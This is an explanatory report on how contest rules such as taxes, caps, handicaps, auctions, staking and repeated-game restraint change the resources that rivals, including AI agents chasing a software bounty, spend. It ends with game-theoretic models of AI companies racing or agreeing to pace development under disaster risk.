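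How much computing a tax on it saves depends on what happens to the revenue. If the organizer of a lottery contest adds the revenue to the prize, the tax doesn't reduce computing at all. An agent that accounts for a fifth of total spending pays a fifth of the tax and has a one in five chance of winning all the revenue, so on average it recovers what it paid. Returning the revenue to the agents in equal shares also weakens the tax. With two agents, each gets back half of its own tax, so a 100 percent tax cuts computing by only a third.

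A ban or a prison sentence may raise no revenue. Kaplan and Wettstein point out that such penalties can leave society worse off, especially if the activity they replace was useful.

Taxes and caps can also shift spending to things they don't cover. Kaplan and Wettstein's example is the University of Oregon, which obeyed strict rules on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. An AI company that faces a tax on chips might spend more on engineers and data, which would reduce electricity use but not necessarily total spending.

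People may not respond to a tax as theory predicts. In the East Anglia lotteries, making each extra unit of effort cost more than the last didn't reduce students' effort. But this pricing also made small efforts cheaper, while a proportional tax makes every effort more expensive.

### Handicaps and head starts

A tax on only the stronger rival handicaps it and can increase the resources the contest uses. Suppose two agents compete in a lottery contest for the $1 million bounty, and one pays four times as much as the other for the same computing. The table applies the formula of Díaz-García and colleagues.

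| Tax | Total payments | Tax revenue | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | $0 | $320,000 |
| 100% on the agent with cheaper computing | $444,000 | $111,000 | $333,000 |
| 100% on both | $320,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |

Taxing only the agent with cheaper computing raises total spending, because it narrows the gap between the two agents' computing costs. The other agent then has a better chance of winning and increases its spending by more than the taxed agent cuts its own.

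Che and Gale (2006), replying to Kaplan and Wettstein, proved more generally that in all-pay auctions, any change that narrows the gap between two contestants' costs increases their expected total cost. Even a rule that applies equally to both can narrow the gap. For example, a cap on money mainly restricts a lobbyist that is good at raising it. If the leading AI company relied more on chips than its rival did, a cap on chips could have the same effect. The companies might then use fewer chips but spend more overall.

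The organizer can instead reduce spending by favouring one of two equally matched agents. If the software company counts each dollar that agent spends as nine, total spending in a lottery contest falls from $500,000 to $180,000, and the favoured agent wins 90 percent of the time.

But the agents would compete to be the favourite if they could, because the favoured agent expects a profit of $810,000 and the other only $10,000. In a lottery contest for that $800,000 difference, they would spend $400,000 between them. Total spending would then be $580,000, more than if the company had treated them equally. The company can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose the favourite.

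The Bonn experiment also tested a handicap that gave the weaker bidder a five in six chance of winning ties. With a cap of 53, theory predicted that this would double total spending from 40 to 80. The weaker bidders raised their average bid from 17.5 to 26.1, but the stronger bidders lowered theirs from 35.2 to 25.7. Total spending therefore barely changed, at 52.8 with even ties and 51.9 with the handicap. As with the cap of 29, the stronger bidders held back more than theory predicts.

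### Excluding a contestant

Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed in 1993 that an organizer can increase total spending in an all-pay auction by excluding the strongest contestant. If the prize is worth $100 to one contestant and $25 to each of two others, their total spending averages at most $15.60. Without the strongest contestant, the other two are evenly matched and their total spending averages $25. In a lottery contest with the same contestants, however, excluding the strongest lowers the total from $22.20 to $12.50.

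An organizer can save resources in an all-pay auction by keeping the favourite and excluding its closest rival. If three contestants value the prize at $100, $25 and $10, excluding the $25 contestant reduces average total spending from $15.60 to $5.50.

In *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, Fehr and Schmid (2017) tested the theory with 144 students in Berlin. In each of 50 rounds, a computer excluded the strongest of three bidders with 50% probability.

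| Values of the prize | All three bid: predicted total | All three bid: observed | Strongest excluded: predicted total | Strongest excluded: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 16 and 15 | 12.3 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| 51, 16 and 15 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Exclusion lowered spending instead of raising it, although in the first group the difference could be due to chance. The strongest bidders usually bid at least 16, the prize's value to their closest rival. That should have guaranteed a win, but the others sometimes bid more than the prize was worth to them, and the strongest bidders lost about 6 percent of these auctions.

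An optimizer might bid the same way. In equilibrium, the strongest bidder expects the same profit from a bid of 16 as from any smaller bid it might make, so a cautious agent can make the safe bid of 16 without lowering its expected profit. If it always bids 16, total spending is at least 16, compared with 14.5 when the organizer excludes it. The theoretical case for keeping the strongest agent therefore depends on that agent randomizing its bids.

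### Who moves first

The organizer may be able to decide who commits money first. Suppose the prize is worth $100 to the favourite and $25 to the underdog. Whoever moves second sees how much the other has committed, and neither can commit more later.

| Order | Total in a lottery contest | Average total in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | $20.00 | $15.60 |
| Underdog first | $12.50 | almost $0 |
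| Favourite first | $25.00 | $25.00 |

In the lottery contest, an underdog that moves first spends about $1.60, because spending more would prompt the favourite to spend more too. The favourite then spends only about $10.90. If the favourite moves first, it spends $25, just enough to keep the underdog out. In the all-pay auction, an underdog that moves first bids nothing, because the favourite would outbid it.

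Organizers who want more effort can let the weaker contestant move second, which Llorente-Saguer and colleagues mention as a way to level the field. Having the weaker contestant move first saves resources. In the lottery contest, both contestants prefer this order to moving at the same time, because it raises the weaker contestant's expected profit from $1 to about $1.60 and the favourite's from $64 to about $76.60. The favourite would make $75 by moving first, so it also prefers to move second. The contestants might therefore choose this order themselves if each could make a visible and final commitment.

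These savings require unequal rivals. In a lottery contest between equals, moving in sequence saves nothing with two agents and increases spending with three or four. People may not achieve the predicted savings, since participants in Fonseca's experiment overbid even after seeing their opponent's bid.

### What rivals know

An organizer can also decide whether to reveal the number of contestants. Suppose an agent in the bounty contest thinks it is equally likely to have one rival or none. If the company reveals the number, the agent spends $250,000 against a rival and only a token amount if it is alone. If the company keeps the number secret, the agent spends $125,000 in either case, so average spending is the same under both policies.

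Boosey and colleagues report that this holds more generally for lottery contests in which each potential contestant enters with the same probability. But their experiment found a difference when people could take a generous sure payment instead of entering. Spending averaged about 17 points per group member when entrants knew how many rivals they had, and about 10 when they didn't. These averages count people who stayed out as spending nothing. Theory predicts about 5 in both cases.

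People who knew they were alone could win without spending anything, but those who knew they had rivals overbid by more than this saved. With a small sure payment, the averages under the two policies were about 20 and 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Boosey and colleagues attribute the overbidding to the pleasure of winning and to regret, so keeping the number of contestants secret would not save resources in a lottery contest between optimizers with neither motive. In contests with other success functions, either disclosing the number or keeping it secret could in theory increase spending.

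Revealing rivals' spending also has mixed effects. Among people, it eventually reduced overbidding in lotteries but increased spending when contestants shared the prize. It helped the Gemini agents with the cooperative prompt keep their bids low.

### Choosing a rule

The table gives each rule's effect on the resources that contestants use, and a form it could take for computing or energy.

| Rule | Effect on resources used | Conditions | Possible form |
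|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer entrants | Lowers them in a lottery contest, but not in an all-pay auction between equals | Owners cannot enter under several names | Invite two teams to work on a repair |
| Less decisive contest | Lowers them | Entry is limited and the organizer can check identities | Draw the winner from all repairs that pass the tests |
| Consolation prize | Lowers them | Entry is limited and even last place pays | Pay losing teams part of the bounty |
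| Tax on outlays | Lowers them, while total payments stay the same | The tax covers all rivals and the winner doesn't receive the revenue | Charge a levy per chip-hour or megawatt-hour |
| Cap on outlays | Lowers them if it is strict enough, but can raise them in an all-pay auction between unequal rivals | Enforcement is strict; giving ties to the favourite prevents the increase | Limit the chip-hours behind each entry |
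| Help for the weaker rival | Usually raises them | The help narrows the gap without reversing it | Subsidize computing for the smaller company |
| Advantage for one of two equals | Lowers them | Rivals cannot compete for the advantage | Choose a team at random for early access to the code |
| Excluding the strongest | Can raise them in an all-pay auction; lowers them in the lottery example | The remaining rivals are close to equal | Bar the largest AI company from a competition |
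| Weaker rival moves first | Lowers them | There are two unequal rivals, and commitments are visible and final | Have the smaller company reserve its chips first, in public |
| Secret number of entrants | No effect in theory in a lottery contest; lowered them in one experiment | The experiment offered people a generous alternative to entering | Keep the list of registered teams private |

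## Replacing the contest with auctions, property rights or agreements

Taxes, caps and handicaps change how much contestants spend, but the losers still forfeit what they spend. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, and the money goes to the seller instead of being used up.

### Selling the right to do the work

Suppose the software company sells one agent the exclusive right to make the repair and collect the $1 million. One agent needs $60,000 of computing, another needs $80,000 and the other eight need at least $100,000. The right is worth $940,000 to the first agent and $920,000 to the second. The company holds a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

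As in any second-price auction, each agent does best to bid its true value. If the cheapest agent bid $900,000, it would lose to the bid of $920,000 and miss a profit of $20,000. Bidding more than $940,000 would change the result only if a rival's bid fell between $940,000 and its own, and then it would win at a loss. So it bids $940,000, pays $920,000 and keeps $20,000 after making the repair. The company pays a net $80,000 for the repair, and the agents use $60,000 of computing instead of the $900,000 they would spend in a lottery contest.

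An auction works only if agents can estimate the cost of the repair and the winner can complete it. If any single agent might fail, the company loses the backup of having several work on the repair.

Agents may also spend money before the auction. Suppose the repair would cost each of two agents $80,000, and either could cut this to $60,000 by spending $15,000 on research. If only one does the research, it gains $20,000 in the auction, which is also what society saves on the repair. If both do, neither earns anything in the auction and each loses its $15,000.

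Influence over officials is a bigger danger. If an official could admit only one bidder and sell it the right for a token price, that favour would be worth more than $900,000 to each of the two cheapest agents. In a lottery contest for it, they would spend about $465,000 between them.

### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to end the speed race in financial markets. The exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and executes them at a single price. Under continuous trading, it processes orders as they arrive, so if news makes a trader's offer out of date and ten equally fast traders react, including the one that made it, that trader has only a one in ten chance of cancelling it in time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm has to buy speed to protect its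 own offers.

In a batch auction, a trader can cancel an outdated offer at any time before the batch closes, and rivals who want to accept it compete on price. Speed matters only when news arrives just before the close. *Libra* (2019) calculates that a trader one millisecond slower than its only rival would win 25 percent of opportunities with two-millisecond batches and 33 percent with three-millisecond batches. The same formula gives 49.5 percent for 100-millisecond batches.

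Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) tested the proposal in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, with groups of six people who chose strategies for trading algorithms. They could pay to cut their algorithm's delay from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. They could also choose between making offers and "sniping", or trying to accept other people's outdated offers.

| Market | Bought speed: continuous | Bought speed: batches | Sniped: continuous | Sniped: batches |
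|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 56% | 20% | 31% | 21% |
| Volatile, few investors | 69% | 32% | 58% | 15% |
| Volatile, more investors | 69% | 21% | 50% | 14% |
| Theory, all three | 100% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The three-second batches may have been too short to make speed worthless. Under the model's formula, a fast sniper in the calm market could expect to gain about 0.013 units of money a second from each slow rival's offers, while speed cost only 0.01.

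The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with similar Korean ones. Adverse selection, the loss traders take when others accept their offers just before the price moves, rose by 36.4 percent. The rest of what investors pay to trade, which covers those traders' other costs and profits, fell by 10.9 percent. Investors' total trading costs rose by 5.1 percent.

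The change coincided with the start of the pandemic, although the main comparison leaves out February to April. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong instead and concludes that continuous trading made trading cheaper. Citadel Securities is itself a large high-speed trading firm. The results from Indriawan and colleagues suggest that the prize for speed grew, but the researchers couldn't separate spending on technology from other costs and profits, so they couldn't show how much rivals spent to win it.

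Some European markets hold auctions that last less than a second, and *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) links them to lower adverse selection. But major exchanges had not adopted batch auctions as their main design when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) appeared. Organizers that profit from a contest have little reason to end it, and exchanges earn more when people trade more. Trading volume in Taiwan rose after the switch, probably because of the races themselves.

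### Auctioning a head start

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, began auctioning a time advantage in April 2025. Every minute, traders bid for an "express lane" in a second-price auction, and the network delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. Its designers hoped that traders would bid money instead of racing and flooding the network with transactions that fail.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, examined 494,608 of these auctions. Overall, 13.8 percent of transactions failed before the auctions began and 12.6 percent failed afterwards, a small drop that could have other causes. In the express lane itself, 30 percent of transactions failed.

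Part of the contest had moved into the lane. A company called Kairos wins auctions and resells access one transaction at a time. In one block, it forwarded six transactions from different senders, and four failed. Each of the six succeeded when the researchers replayed it alone at the start of the block, so the senders were apparently competing for the same opportunities. Senders whose transactions failed paid Kairos nothing.

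Competition for the lane itself was weak, as three bidders won 99.74 percent of the auctions. In February 2026 the two largest trading firms began to buy access from Kairos, the third bidder, instead of regularly bidding against it. The average price of a minute, which had been between $10 and $30, then fell to less than $6. A lower price wastes no resources, because it only leaves more of the prize with the traders. But it gives them more reason to invest in advantages that the auction doesn't sell, such as better price predictions.

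### From mining to deposits

Ethereum used to rely on mining, as Bitcoin still does. In September 2022 it replaced miners with validators, who deposit some of the network's currency. The software chooses validators at random to add blocks, with chances proportional to their deposits. The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute estimated that the network's electricity use fell by more than 99.9 percent.

This is still a lottery contest, but validators can withdraw their deposits later. Their main cost is the income the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose the rewards total $1 million a year and other investments pay 4 percent. People will then deposit about $25 million, because beyond that point validating pays less than investing elsewhere. They give up $1 million of income a year, so from their point of view they dissipate the whole prize. But society loses very little, because a deposit uses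 almost no electricity or machinery.

The change was possible because the miners' guesses had no value beyond determining who added the next block and making cheating expensive. Deposits do both, since the network can confiscate a cheater's deposit. The same reform wouldn't work for the bounty because a deposit cannot repair software.

### Property rights and markets for computing

Secure ownership ends a contest when rivals can no longer gain by spending. Tullock's thieves stop investing in burglary if they can never keep what they steal, and householders can then stop buying locks.

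But people may compete to become the owner. American homestead laws gave land to those who settled it first, and Terry Anderson and Peter Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that this led people to settle too early. Suppose a farm would lose $10,000 a year until a railway arrives in ten years, and would be worth $60,000 from then on. Ignoring interest, an owner with a secure title would wait for the railway before farming. If the land goes to the first settler, someone will settle six years before the railway arrives and lose $60,000 by then, which is all the farm will be worth. Hanson's colonists race to unclaimed stars for the same reason. If the government auctioned the farm today, the buyer could leave it empty until the railway came.

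Computing power usually has an owner already, so agents that want more of it can bid for it. In 1992, Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described Spawn, a system in which programs bought time on idle computers in second-price auctions. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues proposed auctions for dividing resources among AI agents.

Such a market can settle who gets the chips without a contest, but it doesn't ensure that buyers do useful work with them. Agents can still use the chips to compete for other prizes, such as the bounty. An agent that has spent $40,000 on the bounty against a rival's $250,000 expects to win another $2.97 from its next dollar of computing. It would outbid a hospital that could produce $2 of benefit with the same computing, even though the agent gains only by reducing its rival's chance of winning.

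### Restraint in repeated contests

Rivals that meet repeatedly may spend less without any change in the rules. Suppose the same n agents compete in a lottery contest every week for a new company bounty worth V. If they all spend only a token amount, each earns an average of V/n a week. An agent that instead spends a few thousand dollars wins almost all of V that week, but the others then play the Nash equilibrium forever, which leaves each agent with V/n² a week.

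Let δ be the weight that an agent puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. It is less than 1 if the agent is impatient or the series might end. Restraint is worthwhile if

(V/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ V + (V/n²) · δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ(1 − 1/n²) ≥ 1 − 1/n, and so

δ ≥ n / (n + 1)

The threshold is 2/3 for two agents and 10/11 for ten. If agents care equally about every week but the series could end after any week, they must expect it to last at least three weeks with two agents and eleven with ten.

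A less ambitious understanding is easier to maintain. If two agents limit themselves to spending $40,000 each on a $1 million bounty, each expects a profit of $460,000. The most profitable way to cheat is to spend $160,000, which raises the cheater's expected profit that week to $640,000. Since the punishment reduces later profits to $250,000 a week, a weight of about 0.46 is enough to deter cheating.

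Hidden spending makes restraint harder. If the others notice a cheat only after k weeks, it wins k bounties before they respond, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ n / (n + 1)

With a three-week delay, the threshold for two agents rises from 0.67 to 0.87. If the agents never see one another's spending, they have to infer cheating from who wins. An honest rival wins five bounties in a row one time in 32, so the agents must either sometimes punish an honest rival for a lucky streak or let some cheating go unpunished.

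Newcomers can also exploit restraint, which is hard to establish even in fixed groups. The six traders in each of Aldrich and López Vargas's continuous markets could have earned between 16 and 40 units per period by colluding, but they averaged less than 5. The prompt for the Gemini agents that did cut their bids included instructions on how to cooperate.

### Settlements and commitments

Rivals can still settle in a contest that happens only once. If one of two agents competing for the $1 million bounty can make a binding offer, it should pay its rival slightly more than the $250,000 the rival expects to earn by competing. It then keeps almost $750,000.

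Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta tested such offers in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013). Binding offers reduced the number of conflicts, although people rejected about 30 percent of the offers. The offers were also more equal than theory predicts. Non-binding offers helped somewhat too, although theory predicts no effect. In a contest with open entry, however, regular settlements would attract owners who enter only to be paid to leave.

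AI agents might be able to make commitments that people cannot. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied players that submit programs able to read one another's code. For the bounty, each agent could submit a program that spends a token amount if its rival's program is identical and $250,000 otherwise. An owner who rewrites their program to cheat faces a rival that spends $250,000, so restraint is an equilibrium even in a single contest. In practice, a neural network's code doesn't plainly show what the network will do, and an owner could secretly run another agent.

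The agents could instead leave deposits with a third party and lose them if they overspend. With two agents, cheating raises expected profit from about $500,000 to almost $1 million, so a deposit of $500,000 each would make cheating unprofitable. Ten agents would need to deposit $900,000 each. Honest agents get their money back, but the third party must be able to measure all the computing every agent uses.

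Commitments can also serve as threats. In a contest for a $1 million prize, if one agent could bind itself to spend $1 million against any active rival, the rival would do best to stay out. If both agents bound themselves this way before learning of the other's commitment, they would spend $2 million in total.

### Agreements to pace AI development

Leaders of AI companies have said they would prefer to slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it (Fudenberg and Koh 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Gan's common rule requires someone who can impose a slower pace. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead ask when two profit-seeking firms would stop voluntarily.

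In this model, each firm's technology advances until the firm stops for good. Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both firms stop. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and follow.

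If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though disaster is then certain. In one of their examples, disaster has a 63 percent chance of striking within a year of racing, and firms discount profits at 10 percent a year. The average delay would have to exceed 15 years for racing forever to be an equilibrium there, and stopping together would still be one too.

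Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The same example then gives these results:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Willing firms may stop together or race forever |
| 7 to 28 months | Both firms always race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Willing firms may stop together, and endless racing becomes less likely as the delay shrinks |

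Faster news can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose the firms plan to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof means a long exposure to disaster, so each firm does better to stop as planned. When news is faster, waiting is less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm can safely stop first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

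In this example, the trap exists only if firms believe there is about a 7 to 12 percent chance that their rival is willing to stop. If they believe the chance is higher, faster news never rules out stopping. The result supports building trust along with monitoring, but it is a weak argument against monitoring.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a fixed rate. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research, and the threat of a race can deter each of them from going faster. Pacing is an equilibrium only if racing is dangerous enough. Because the firms count only their own profits, a risk that is far too high for society may still be too low to make them slow down.

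Companies can also make progress internally before they release a model, so a firm whose rival sees only released models can race unnoticed for a while and build a lead that the rival never closes. The table applies the paper's condition to an example in which risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 50 percent a year, and equal progress by its rival lowers it by 40 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount profits at 20 percent a year. All percentages are continuous rates.

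| Annual risk of disaster | Longest release delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 15% | 44 months |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could shorten the delay by tracking companies' internal progress. The evaluators would need access to every company able to race, and Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only two.

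Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported it. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in the lead. If they are right, companies would compete for a new prize, a say in who may advance and how fast.
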